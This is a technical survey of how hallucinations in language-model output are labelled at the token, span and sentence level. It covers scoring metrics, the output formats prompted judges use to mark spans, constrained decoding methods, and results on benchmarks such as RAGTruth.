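# Prompting Language Models to Label Hallucinations in Tokens, Spans and Sentences

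## What the labels are and how they are scored

A hallucination is content in a language model's output that is false or that the supplied evidence does not support. Hallucinated text usually reads as fluently as the text around it, so people have to check the content to find it, which is slow. It is cheaper to ask a chat model to mark the hallucinated words, or the sentences that contain them. A general-purpose chat model that does this from instructions alone, without training for the task, is called a prompted judge. The main alternative is a fine-tuned detector, a model trained on text with labelled hallucinations.

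Researchers compare the two by scoring their marks against gold labels, the reference labels that annotators attached to the same text. The result is normally a single number between 0 and 1. It needs careful interpretation because the same mark can score 0, 0.35 or 1 depending on how the researchers set up the comparison.

### Two criteria for a hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to its source text. Summarization research also judged outputs against the source document. As models became more capable, people began using the word for any fluent statement that is wrong about the world.

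Both meanings of "hallucination" are still in use, and each has its own criterion. A claim fails the faithfulness criterion if the given source does not support it, even if it is true, and fails the factual correctness criterion only if it is false.

An example from CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, shows the difference between factual correctness and faithfulness. A model has to summarize a passage in which a man named Deckard buys his wife a Nubian goat. The summary says that the Nubian goat is a British domestic breed, which is true but unfaithful because the passage never mentions it. A summary can also be faithful but false if it repeats a mistake in its source, as Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium*, a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ.

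Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the two criteria in formal terms for question answering. Let R be the reference answers that come with a question, and split a model's answer into separate claims. Then:

- the answer is a hallucination under faithfulness if it contains at least one claim that R does not support;
- the answer is a hallucination under factual correctness if it contains at least one claim that R contradicts, or at least one specific claim (a date, a name, a number) that is false.

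The criteria agree on a correct bare answer, on a correct answer with a false detail added, and on a wrong answer that contradicts the reference. They differ on a correct answer with a true detail that the short reference leaves out, so it matters whether an answer contradicts a source or only goes beyond it. A contradiction is usually called an intrinsic hallucination. An addition that the source neither supports nor rules out is called an extrinsic hallucination, and only this kind can easily be true.

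Contradictions can also cause problems. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked for his address, replies that he is fictional and has none. A summarization researcher would probably call that a hallucination, while a researcher in open-ended question answering would not. The formula for factual correctness would arguably flag the reply as well, since the first half of the formula treats the reference as true.

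*HalluLens* (2025) reserves "hallucination" for inconsistency with the user's input or the training data and treats factuality as a separate matter. Under this definition, a model that correctly repeats outdated training data is wrong but not hallucinating. Most benchmarks define the term more loosely, so readers have to check the criterion each time. Valjakka and colleagues found that most of the judge models they tested agreed more with human labels when the prompt asked for factual correctness, the criterion the humans had used.

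### Tokens, spans and sentences

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. Sequence labelling gives every token in a text a label, here hallucinated or not. A span is a continuous stretch of text. *SOPO* (2026), a paper on training a span detector, uses the common convention of recording each span as a start and an end character position, where the character at the end position is not part of the span. Under this convention, an answer without hallucinations has an empty set of spans.

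If the source gives a different year, the hallucinated span in the sentence "The company was founded in 1987." is the four digits, or [27, 31) with characters counted from zero.

Span and token labels convert into each other with little loss. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, turns each span into BIO tags, which mark a token as the beginning of a span, inside one or outside, and counts tokens tagged as beginning or inside as hallucinated. Span labels can be converted into sentence labels just as mechanically. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), a collection of span-labelled datasets from six tasks, labels a sentence as hallucinated if any marked span overlaps it, and applies the same rule to the gold spans and the detector's. A whole response can be labelled from its sentences in the same way. Sentence labels can't be converted back into span or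 token labels, because they don't identify which words are hallucinated.

*Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026), which describes its own detector, gives an example of that loss. A mushroom grows in China according to the source, but in northern China according to the answer. A span label can mark "northern" without marking the rest of the sentence. Spans cannot mark omissions, though. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of answers that models wrote from the output of software tools, includes a category for answers that leave out something the user needed, but gives it no spans because the missing words are not there to mark.

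The two kinds of detector reach a span by different routes. A token classifier outputs one label or score for each input token. Internally it computes a vector for every token and passes each vector through a small classifier. The simplest version that CH-Wang and colleagues test is

p(token i is hallucinated) = σ(w · hᵢ + b),

where hᵢ is the vector for token i, w and b are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A cut-off turns the score into a label. The position comes for free, because the i-th output belongs to the i-th token.

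A prompted judge, by contrast, can only write more text. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) stress in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* that it has no explicit mechanism for pointing at its input. It can quote the words it labels as hallucinated, copy out the whole text with tags around them, or give their positions as numbers. A program must then match this answer to specific characters in the text. Some fine-tuned detectors also write out their spans, so they have the same problem.

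Labeling can therefore produce location errors and selection errors. A location error is a failure to tie a proposed span to the right place in the text. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) gives the example of a judge that returns the name "Charles" for a text in which the name occurs several times, without indicating which occurrence to mark. A selection error is a failure to choose the right text to mark. An overlap score alone does not show which kind of error occurred.

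### Scoring a partly right mark

Let P be the set of characters that the detector marked and G the set of characters in the gold spans. The bars count the characters in a set. The standard overlap scores are:

- precision = |P ∩ G| / |P|, the share of the marked text that is in the gold label;
- recall = |P ∩ G| / |G|, the share of the gold text that the detector marked;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), their harmonic mean;
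- IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|, the text marked by both sides divided by the text marked by either.

Most papers call this F1 span F1, whether they count characters or tokens. IoU (intersection over union) was the main measure in Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 shared task on marking hallucinated spans in 14 languages. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) gives the character-level formula for IoU. For any single pair of P and G, F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so either score can be calculated from the other, and F1 is higher unless both are 0 or both are 1.

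Stricter scores count each span as a whole, as either found or missed. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark on the text passages that justify a model's decisions, adapted such a score from computer vision. It counts a predicted span as a match if its IoU with some gold span exceeds 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted spans that match, recall is the share of gold spans that are matched, and F1 combines them as before.

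If a judge marks "was founded in 1987" in the sentence above, the mark is 19 characters long and contains all 4 characters of the gold span.

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Character precision | 4/19 = 0.21 |
| Character recall | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Character F1 | 0.35 |
| Character IoU | 4/19 = 0.21 |
| F1 with a match threshold of IoU 0.5 | 0 |
| F1 for exact boundaries | 0 |
| F1 for any overlap at all | 1.00 |
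| Sentence label | correct |

The judge found the error but marked too much text. This is a mild selection error, and a person correcting the sentence would lose a second or two. Yet the scores cover the full range. The sentence label can also be correct when the judge misses the error. If the judge had marked "company" instead of the year, the overlap would be zero, but the sentence label would still be correct.

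Any of these thresholds can be changed. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors, tried a range of IoU thresholds and chose 0.2, which agreed best with a language model's judgments of whether two spans mark the same error. It counts words instead of characters, so our judge matches one word in four, and its IoU of 0.25 passes.

Boundaries can also differ in the other direction, when the annotators mark a whole clause and the detector marks only the wrong word in it. F1 and IoU are symmetric, so swapping the two spans in the example leaves both unchanged. Belikova and Rykov think a precise mark inside a broad gold span should score higher, and they propose Span Coverage F1, which gives full credit to a predicted span that lies entirely within a gold span and none to one that extends outside it. They tried it on 376 cases from Mu-SHROOM in which one annotator's marks lay inside the combined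 marks of the others. Those cases averaged 0.03 on exact boundaries, 0.50 on IoU, 0.61 on character F1 and 1.00 on the new score. However, a detector can also score 1.00 by marking a single character inside each gold span, which covers about 3% of the text. Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting the new score alongside an overlap score.

When every token counts equally, one long span can outweigh many short ones. To avoid this, CH-Wang and colleagues compute how much of each gold span the predicted spans cover, and how much of each predicted span the gold spans cover, then average over spans. They also ask annotators to mark the smallest stretch of text that would have to change to make the response faithful. Under this rule, "1987" is the right gold span and the judge's longer span should be penalized. Other datasets use different annotation rules. Belikova and Rykov show one prediction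 whose "span-level" score ranges from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on the annotated unit and the metric, so comparing span scores across papers is mostly uninformative unless both match.

### Two traps in reading the scores

The first trap is the detector that flags everything. Suppose that a share p of all the text in a dataset is hallucinated. A detector that marks every character has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so with the counts pooled over the whole dataset

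F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

The share of hallucinated words varies widely between datasets. In SHAM-Bench, Huang and Lane find that 4% of words are hallucinated in question answering from RAGTruth, a corpus of answers that models wrote from supplied documents, and 47% in an older set of machine-written summaries. Flagging every word would get a pooled F1 of about 0.08 on the first dataset and 0.64 on the second. A pooled F1 of 0.6 would therefore be a strong result on the first but worse than flagging every word on the second.

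Random guessing also gets its best F1 by flagging every item. If each item is flagged with probability q, precision is about p, the fraction of items that are hallucinated, and expected recall is q. F1 is then roughly 2pq / (p + q), which grows with q and is highest at q = 1. CH-Wang and colleagues tuned a random guesser of this kind as a baseline for labelling whole responses in three tasks, where 28%, 70% and 54% of responses contained a hallucination. Its F1 scores were 0.43, 0.79 and 0.71. With q = 1, the formula gives 0.44, 0.82 and 0.70.

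Coarser labels further raise the score that comes from flagging everything, because a single hallucinated word makes the whole unit count as hallucinated. In the older summaries, which average about 20 words, 47% of the words are hallucinated but 91% of the summaries contain a hallucination, so flagging every summary would score 0.95. This partly explains why scores look better on larger units.

The organizers of Mu-SHROOM guarded against the trap by publishing two dummy systems, one that marks every character and one that marks none (*NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025). *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) reports that a trained system beat the dummies in every language except Chinese, where it lost narrowly to the one that marks everything.

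The way F1 is averaged can also mislead. Pooled F1 adds up the characters of all examples and computes one score, while per-example F1 computes a score for each example and takes the mean. If an answer has no hallucinations and the detector marks none, its per-example F1 is zero divided by zero, which is usually set to 1. The same answer has no effect on pooled F1.

Pooled and per-example scores can be very different. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are clean and the other 20 each contain one hallucinated span of 10 characters. A detector marks 5 of the 20 spans exactly, misses the other 15 and marks nothing in the clean answers. Its pooled precision is 1, its pooled recall is 0.25 and its pooled F1 is 0.40. Its per-example average is 0.85, because it gets full credit for 85 answers. A detector that never marks anything would score 0 pooled and 0.80 per example.

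Štulc and Drchal chose pooling for this reason. In two of their datasets, neither about hallucination, roughly half of the examples have nothing to mark. They note that a model that never returns a usable span reaches a per-example F1 of 50%. With pooling, any mark on a clean example still lowers precision.

Papers do not always make clear which average they use, and readers sometimes have to infer it. Huang and Lane report an average span F1 for examples without any annotated hallucination. A pooled F1 on such examples could not exceed zero, so the scores in SHAM-Bench are very likely per-example averages. For per-example averages, the baseline to beat is often a detector that flags nothing, which scores the share of clean examples in the data. The floor of 2p / (1 + p) does not apply to these averages.

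## Why chat models misplace their marks: controlled tests of output formats

After a prompted judge finds a hallucination, it still has to report the location in text. To measure how much accuracy is lost at this step, researchers keep the model and the input texts fixed and change only the answer format. If the score changes by more than the usual variation between runs, the format is responsible. These tests cannot show how well a model recognizes hallucinations, and the ones below all use other tasks. The most common task is named entity recognition, in which the model marks the names of people, organizations and places. Names are fairly easy to recognize, so a very low score usually suggests that the model had trouble marking them. All F1 scores below are in percent.

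### A text generator cannot point

*GPT-NER* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was early to describe the mismatch between sequence labelling and text generation. In sequence labelling tasks such as finding names, a token classifier gives each token exactly one label, but a text generator produces a string whose length and order need not match the input.

One paper compares three output formats for marking names, using GPT-3 on 100 newswire sentences with 32 worked examples in every prompt. When GPT-3 had to write a label for each word, its F1 was 29.75, and it often produced the wrong number of labels, especially for long sentences. (The paper's illustration has the same fault, with four labels for the five words "White House is in Washington".) When GPT-3 wrote each name with its starting position, its F1 was 38.73, partly because it mixed up character positions and word positions. Its F1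 was 92.68 when it copied the sentence and put @@ and ## around each name.

GPT-3 is long obsolete, but its results still show how much the output format can matter. Its scores on the same sentences differed by more than 50 points between formats, so the two low scores are poor evidence about whether it could recognize names. *A Survey of Spanish Clinical Language Models* (2023) describes a similar problem on medical text, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 found some of the entities but put most of them in the wrong place. The survey also notes that the obvious fix is to attach a small classifier to the model's internal vectors, but that OpenAI's interface offered no straightforward way to do this.

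Even with full access to a model, this fix runs into causal masking. Chat models learn by predicting the next token, so during training they must not see the tokens that come later. The mask enforces this inside the attention mechanism, through which each token draws information from others. As Dukić and Šnajder (2024), in *Looking Right is Sometimes Right*, set it out, the attention weights are

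softmax((QKᵀ + M) / √d),

where Q and K hold vectors computed from the tokens and d is the length of those vectors. The mask M is 0 for a token itself and everything before it, and −∞ for everything after it. Softmax turns −∞ into a weight of zero, so the vector for a word contains nothing about the words that follow.

For example, the GPT-NER prompts include the sentences "Columbus is a city" and "Columbus is a sailor". With the mask in place, a model that reads either sentence from the start computes the same vector for "Columbus", so a classifier that uses only that vector can't label it a place in one sentence and not in the other.

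Dukić and Šnajder fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a model from 2023, as a token classifier for names. It scored 74.4 with the causal mask, 90.8 with the mask removed from all layers, and 92.0 with it removed from only the middle half. The gain depends on the task. For opinions in restaurant reviews, removing the mask from all layers lowered the score from 48.2 to 40.2, but removing it from a single quarter of the layers raised the score to 54.6. Very small models did not improve when the mask was removed.

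The mask does less harm to a prompted judge. The judge writes its answer after reading the whole text, so every token of the answer can attend to all of it. However, the answer is no longer tied to any position in the text.

### Three ways to write down a span

Suppose a source dates a company's founding to 1978 and its move to Oslo to 1987. A model then writes, "The company was founded in 1987 and moved to Oslo in 1987." Only the first 1987 is a hallucination. The table shows what a prompted judge would write in each of the three formats.

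| Format | What the judge writes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging a copy | The company was founded in `@@1987##` and moved to Oslo in 1987. | The copy differs from the original |
| Giving positions | `[27:31]` | The numbers are guesses |
| Quoting | `"1987"` | The quote fits two places, or none |

Tagging relies on an exact copy, but language models tend to tidy up what they copy. Semin and colleagues list corrected typos, changed capitals and, from earlier research, corrected facts. In the example, a judge might write "founded in `@@1978##`". The judge has clearly found the error, but the tagged year is not in the original, so a strict program would discard the mark. This could be a particular problem for hallucinations, since the words that need marking are often the ones a model is likely to correct. None of these tests measures how often this happens.

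Models can also miscopy text when it is long or repetitive. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce long strings of two symbols and long lists of numbers. All three failed on a substantial fraction, and accuracy on longer inputs often fell well below 50%. The distance between a token and its copy depends on the length of the text, which makes it hard for a model to learn to look up the right position. The evidence suggests that models partly rely on finding an earlier place where the last few tokens also occurred and writing whatever came next there. Repetitive text contains several such places, and in strings built from one short repeated block, accuracy fell as more of the repeats were left intact.

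Ordinary prose is much easier to copy. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) found that models from 2024 copied passages from recent research papers perfectly. With randomized Lorem Ipsum paragraphs of about 500 tokens, where meaning gives no help, copying errors started mainly at tokens that were followed by different tokens in different parts of the text. When copying an answer of a few sentences, then, a capable model is probably more likely to "correct" something than to lose its place.

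Models get character positions wrong because of tokenization. A model receives each token as a unit, without its individual letters. If "founded" is one token, the model must have learned indirectly that it has seven letters. To write "27" as the position of the year, it would have to add up the lengths of all the tokens before it. Models struggle with positions even inside a single word. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models, all released before 2025, on finding the position of a letter in strings of 4 to 10 characters. Average accuracy was 43.6% for the first occurrence of the letter and 32.4% for the last, compared with 77.3% for counting how often a letter occurs. Accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer, but the number of tokens in the word made almost no difference.

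One remedy is to write the positions into the text, so that the judge can copy a number instead of working it out. Semin and colleagues give an example in which Gemma-4-31B had to mark an error in a Czech translation. With raw positions, it marked "tadla budete l", which starts in the middle of one word and ends after the first letter of another. When every word had a number in front of it, the model marked "budete letět" and the comma after it. However, the added numbers may make the text harder for the model to understand.

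When the judge quotes a hallucination, it only has to copy a short piece of text, but the copy must match the original exactly. Llama-3.3-70B returned "Saint-Gaudens" from a text that had spaces around the hyphen, so an exact search for that string finds nothing. A quote is also ambiguous if the same words appear more than once, as with the two 1987s. The judge can specify which occurrence it means, which requires counting, or quote some surrounding words, such as "founded in 1987 and", which gives it more to copy.

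Prompts for hallucination detection use quoting too. The prompt in *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) requires a list of spans, each quoted verbatim from the answer. *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an entry in the Mu-SHROOM shared task, requires a character-for-character match, including punctuation, capitals and spacing, with Persian and Arabic numerals left in their own script. Another entry, *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), tried both quoting and a method that compares the answer with a corrected version and marks every word the correction deletes or replaces. This second method makes use of the model's tendency to correct text, but it would also mark any needless rewording.

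### How much the format matters

Semin and colleagues compared the formats on four tasks:

- names in 7,523 texts from 13 languages;
- grammatical errors in 504 essays by learners of English;
- translation errors in 867 texts, which the model has to compare with the original;
- a synthetic task with 1,000 sequences of random words, in which the model has to find a pattern that occurs many times but counts only next to certain other words.

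The tests used four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The score is a strict version of character F1 that gives credit only if the label, such as "person" or "major error", is also right.

The effect is clearest in Llama-3.3-70B, the oldest of the five models. On names, it scored 27.7 with raw character positions, 70.0 with positions written into the input, 81.7 with quoting and 82.8 with tagging. The results for GPT-5-mini are closer to what a user of a commercial chat model would get.

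| Format (GPT-5-mini, strict F1) | Names | Grammar | Translation | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 74.3 | 37.4 | 12.2 | 73.0 |
| Raw positions | 38.3 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 48.8 |
| Positions written into the input | 78.9 | 27.1 | 11.3 | 83.2 |
| Quoting | 79.0 | 22.4 | 12.1 | 48.4 |
| Quoting with occurrence number | 79.5 | 26.7 | 12.3 | 76.4 |

Raw positions are a bad choice on every task. Among the other formats, the best one depends on the text. Tagging has a clear lead on grammar, where an average essay contains 14 errors and many of them are only a few letters long. Quoting is also harder there because when a word is missing, the model has to quote the word before the gap. On the pattern task, a plain quote doesn't show which repeat is meant. Adding an occurrence number adds 28 points on that task but almost nothing on names, where repeats are rare.

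Semin and colleagues conclude that tagging is the most robust format overall. Part of that robustness comes from their program for matching the tagged words to the original text. If the model's copy differs from the original, the program estimates where the tagged words should be and takes the nearest match, so a small error elsewhere in the copy doesn't misplace the label.

Tagging also produces the longest answers when marks are rare. For a text of n characters with m spans of average length l, the answers in this experiment are about n + 28m characters long for tagging, 17m for positions and 13 + m(29 + l) for quoting. The average translation has 250 characters and 2.2 error spans of 14 characters, so its answers are about 312 characters long for tagging, 37 for positions and 107 for quoting.

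### Forcing an exact copy

Researchers with full access to a model can prevent copying errors as it writes. Before each token, the model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and these logits determine each token's probability of being picked next. Before the model picks, a program can set the logits of unwanted tokens to −∞, which makes their probability zero.

LogitMatch, the method that Semin and colleagues propose, does this for quotes:

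1. The model writes its list of spans freely until it reaches the field for the quoted text.
2. For the first token of the quote, the program allows only tokens that occur in the input. The model picks one, say "Saint".
3. The program then allows only the token that comes next in the input, here the hyphen with its space, or a closing quotation mark.
4. Step 3 repeats until the model closes the quote, and then it writes freely again.

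The model can no longer write "Saint-Gaudens" without spaces. The program has to allow every token that correctly continues the text, however the input was tokenized, because the input may contain "Hello" as one token while the model writes it as "Hel" and "lo".

LogitMatch had mixed results. On grammar, it raised plain quoting's score from 12.1 to 17.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.5 to 23.0 for Mistral-Small-24B, but tagging scored higher, at 27.2 and 31.3. On names, it scored slightly lower than plain quoting for two models, with 73.3 against 74.1 for Qwen3-8B and 79.8 against 81.7 for Llama-3.3-70B. It also doesn't show which occurrence of a repeated string is meant, since "1987" is a valid quote from both places in the example.

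Štulc and Drchal apply the same idea to tagging, which does resolve repeats. Semin and colleagues had tried this and given up because a token can straddle the boundary between the text and a tag. Štulc and Drchal solve this with a trie, a tree in which each path from the root spells out a sequence of bytes. The program stores every token in the vocabulary at the point where its spelling ends. To find the allowed tokens, it walks down the tree along the text the model still has to copy and collects every token it passes.

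If the remaining text starts with "1987 and moved", the program collects whichever of "1", "19", "198" and "1987" are in the vocabulary. "1978" lies on a different branch, so a judge that would otherwise have corrected the year has to copy "1987". Since the walk also collects tokens shorter than those in the input, a tag can open or close in the middle of a word. This matters for translation errors, 22% of which begin or end inside a word, typically at a wrong grammatical ending.

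A second component, a finite-state machine, keeps track of where the output is and what may come next:

- Outside a span, the model may copy more text or open a tag.
- Inside a tag, it may only complete a label from the permitted list.
- Inside a span, it may copy more text or, once the span contains some, close it.
- It may end the answer only after copying the whole input.

A cursor moves through the input as the model copies it. When the model opens a tag, the cursor's position gives the start of the span. The cursor is at 27 for the first "1987" and at 53 for the second, so there is no need to search for the span afterwards. If a model reasons before answering, the constraint begins only when the reasoning ends.

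Štulc and Drchal tested this with six open-weight models on six datasets. Two datasets contain names, and the others contain toxic comments, answers to questions about legal passages, translation errors and grammatical errors. The output failed to reproduce the input in 56 of 255,312 constrained generations, or 0.022%. In all 56, the model either never finished reasoning or ran out of tokens while copying, rather than making a copying error.

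Without the constraint, the same prompts produced altered text in 34.6% of generations. That figure averages over the models that ran with every method, and it includes more than silent corrections, because the smallest model, gemma-4-E2B, often made no real attempt at a copy. Without reasoning, its outputs for the legal passages stopped after 32 tokens on average, and 99% of them failed to reproduce the passage. The scoring was also strict, since an output with a single changed character lost all its spans. Under these rules, gemma-4-31B scored 36.3 on grammar with unconstrained tagging, compared with 52.9 in the experiment by Semin and colleagues. The prompts differed too, but that experiment's more lenient program probably explains a good part of the gap.

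The third method, quoting with a few words of context, lost 8.5% of its spans, and 22.4% on the legal passages, because the quoted context did not occur in the input. Constrained tagging loses none. The table gives the average strict F1 over the three models that ran with all three methods, each at two reasoning settings.

| Dataset | Constrained tagging | Unconstrained tagging | Quoting with context |
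|---|---|---|---|
| Names, English | 70.4 | 57.1 | 77.1 |
| Names, 12 languages | 66.5 | 62.7 | 84.0 |
| Toxic comments | 16.9 | 24.2 | 27.9 |
| Legal questions | 34.4 | 32.4 | 33.4 |
| Translation errors | 9.6 | 7.8 | 9.5 |
| Grammatical errors | 24.7 | 21.5 | 37.6 |

Despite its lost spans, quoting did better on four of the six datasets and was roughly even on the other two. The smallest model lowers the averages for tagging, but quoting also did better with Qwen3.8-27B on both sets of names.

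LogitMatch and constrained tagging both need the logits at every step. A chat interface that returns only text doesn't provide them, so GPT-5-mini ran without LogitMatch. People who use such a model as a judge can only choose a sensible format and search for the quotes afterwards.

### Location errors and selection errors

Constrained tagging makes location errors impossible, but a model can still select the wrong span or give a well-chosen span the wrong label. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3 to tag locations, it returned "Rare @@Hendrix## song sells for $17". GPT-3 copied the text perfectly and the position of the mark is unambiguous, but it tagged a musician as a location.

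Štulc and Drchal sorted each method's errors by type, and the pattern explains most of the results in the table. On the English names, constrained tagging missed 2.9% of the gold spans, while quoting missed 6.1%. However, 12.8% of constrained tagging's marks had the right label but the wrong boundaries, compared with 3.7% for quoting. On the legal passages, the gold answers averaged 63 characters, while the marks averaged 138 characters with constrained tagging and 35 with quoting.

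A model that copies out the whole text can decide at each candidate span whether to open a tag, and Štulc and Drchal found that it tends to open too many. A model that quotes the hallucinated spans has to come up with each one itself, which may be why it marks less text and misses more hallucinations.

So the format affects which text the model selects, as well as whether a program can find it again, which makes every comparison above harder to interpret. The gap between 27.7 and 82.8 for Llama-3.3-70B must be mostly location errors, because raw positions often cut through words. A gap of 5 or 10 points between tagging and quoting could come from errors in either selection or location, and the F1 score alone can't distinguish them. If a person reviews the marks afterwards, a format that produces too many marks may be preferable, since deleting a false mark is easier than noticing a missing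 one.

Constraints on form alone have very little effect on scores. Štulc and Drchal also tested quoting with a grammar that guarantees a well-formed list with valid labels, and scores changed by at most 1.8 points in either direction.

Length is a bigger problem. Most models proposed fewer spans when 64 sentences were joined into one input, which contained over a hundred names on average. On the multilingual names, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting found 81.0% of the gold text when quoting from single sentences, but only 17.6% when quoting from the joined input. With constrained tagging, it fell from 88.3% to 46.9%. Gemma-4-31B, which ran only with tagging, fell only from 89.6% to 85.2%. Tagging fixes the location of each mark, but it doesn't stop a weaker model from missing names in a long text.

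### What reasoning adds and costs

Reasoning helps most where the format is the obstacle. When Semin and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen3-8B, its score on names with raw positions rose from 19.1 to 69.8. In its reasoning, the model could number the characters one by one instead of guessing. Tagging rose from 73.3 to 84.3 on names and from 40.2 to 89.4 on the pattern task. But numbering every character takes many tokens, and some runs hit the limit of 16,384 before the model had written an answer. This may partly explain why the score for raw positions on the long essays fell from 10.4 to 6.7.

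More reasoning helps less when constrained tagging prevents location errors. Štulc and Drchal found that, under constrained tagging, it raised each model's average over the six datasets by 2.6 to 6.7 points. The effect varied widely between datasets. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gained 25.4 points on grammar but lost 5.4 on the multilingual names. At medium effort, gpt-oss-20b used 1,290 reasoning tokens per text, compared with 207 at low effort, and took almost four times as long.

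Reasoning made little difference on translation errors. Across both experiments and all formats, its effect ranged from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 3.

### Translation errors as the nearest test

Of these tasks, marking translation errors is the most similar to marking hallucinations, because the model compares a text with a source and marks what is wrong, much as it would under the faithfulness criterion. The best strict F1 in any format is about 14. Gemma-4-31B scored 14.2 with tagging in the experiment by Semin and colleagues, and 14.0 with constrained tagging in the experiment by Štulc and Drchal. GPT-5-mini's highest score was 12.5.

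The severity labels explain some of this. Annotators had rated each error as minor or major, and strict F1 gives no credit for a mark with the wrong rating. Under constrained tagging, models rated 72% of minor errors as major even when they marked the boundaries exactly. Hallucination marks often have no severity rating, so the score that ignores severity is the fairer comparison. On that score, Gemma-4-31B gets 34.0 with the constraint and 34.1 without it.

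Location errors seem to be a minor part of the problem on this task. In the constrained runs that Štulc and Drchal analyzed, 67% of the gold spans overlapped with no mark at all, and 64% of the marks overlapped with no gold span. A better format can't remove these selection errors. Gemma-4-31B's scores with raw positions and with tagging differed by about 6 points on translation errors, while switching from raw positions to tagging gained Llama-3.3-70B 55 points on names. If hallucinations behave like translation errors, a good format will still help, but it won't make the marks reliable.

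That is an extrapolation, since neither experiment includes hallucination data. On such data, Huang and Lane find that many apparent errors are disagreements about boundaries, which would make the marks look worse than they are. The range of models is also limited. Apart from GPT-5-mini, all are open-weight models with at most about 120 billion parameters. The strongest commercial models of late 2026 may copy ordinary text more faithfully and choose spans better. Nobody outside the companies can run the constrained half of these experiments on those models, because their interfaces don't give full access to the logits.

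## Benchmarks with marked spans: prompted judges against detectors trained on the same data

In the usual experiment, researchers take a set of texts with marked hallucinations, train a detector on most of them, and test it and a prompted judge on the rest. The trained detector usually scores higher, but it has also had the chance to learn how these particular annotators mark text, and it is hard to say how much of its lead comes from that. In this section, F1, precision and recall are in percent, while the scores for PsiloQA and Mu-SHROOM run from 0 to 1.

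### RAGTruth

Most later work uses *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from the output of six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarized news articles, and, in a task called data-to-text, described restaurants and bars from structured business data and customer reviews. Of the 17,790 responses, 43% contain at least one hallucination.

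The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field and earned $25 an hour. Two of them marked each response independently, and a third reviewed it if their marks differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. The annotators applied the faithfulness criterion even to small details, such as the name of a local officer.

Niu and colleagues held back 2,700 responses as a test set and fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on the rest. They also prompted GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo to decide whether each test response contained a hallucination and to list any hallucinated spans.

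| Detector | Response precision | Response recall | Response F1 | Span precision | Span recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | 37.1 | 92.3 | 52.9 | 7.8 | 35.3 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 46.9 | 97.9 | 63.4 | 18.4 | 60.9 | 28.3 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 76.9 | 80.7 | 78.7 | 55.6 | 50.2 | 52.7 |

All three models are now outdated, but GPT-4-turbo's errors are still instructive. Overall, it flagged almost every response that contained a hallucination, but the annotators found no hallucination in more than half of the responses it flagged. On data-to-text, its recall was 100% and its precision 64.3%, about what it would have scored by flagging every response.

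Its overall score of 63.4 also looks weaker when compared with flagging every response as hallucinated, which would score at most 57. A detector can't flag more responses than there are, so the share of hallucinated responses is at most precision divided by recall. For GPT-3.5-turbo that ratio is 40%, which gives the limit of 57.

Dividing span recall by span precision gives the ratio of the text a detector marked to the text the annotators marked, because both scores have the same numerator, the overlap with the gold label. By this ratio, GPT-4-turbo marked 3.3 times as much text as the annotators, and the fine-tuned Llama marked 0.9 times as much.

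GPT-4-turbo had higher recall than the fine-tuned Llama but lower precision, because it selected text that the annotators had not marked. Location errors can't explain the gap between the two models. Both write out their spans as text, and a quote that a program can't find lowers recall, where GPT-4-turbo did better.

The fine-tuned detector was accurate enough to be useful, despite a span F1 of only 52.7. Niu and colleagues used it to choose between responses from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B to the same task. With a random choice, 52.4% of the chosen responses contained a hallucination. Choosing the response with fewer detected spans lowered that to 41.1%. In 328 of the 450 test tasks at least one response had no detected spans, and choosing such a response lowered the rate to 19.3%.

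### LettuceDetect, a small token classifier

Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, reached these scores with a token classifier that has 396 million parameters rather than 13 billion. It is based on ModernBERT, an encoder. Encoders read text but don't write any, so they need no causal mask.

The training works as follows:

1. A program joins the source, the question and the answer into one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens. The longest example in RAGTruth has 2,632, so nothing is lost.
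2. ModernBERT, with a small classifier added on top, outputs a probability p for every token that it is hallucinated.
3. For each token of the answer, the program computes a loss, which is −log p if the annotators marked the token and −log(1 − p) if they didn't. Tokens of the source and the question have no loss.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, in six passes through the training data, and keeps the version with the best token F1.

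In use, the detector marks every answer token with a probability above 0.5 and joins neighbouring marked tokens into spans.

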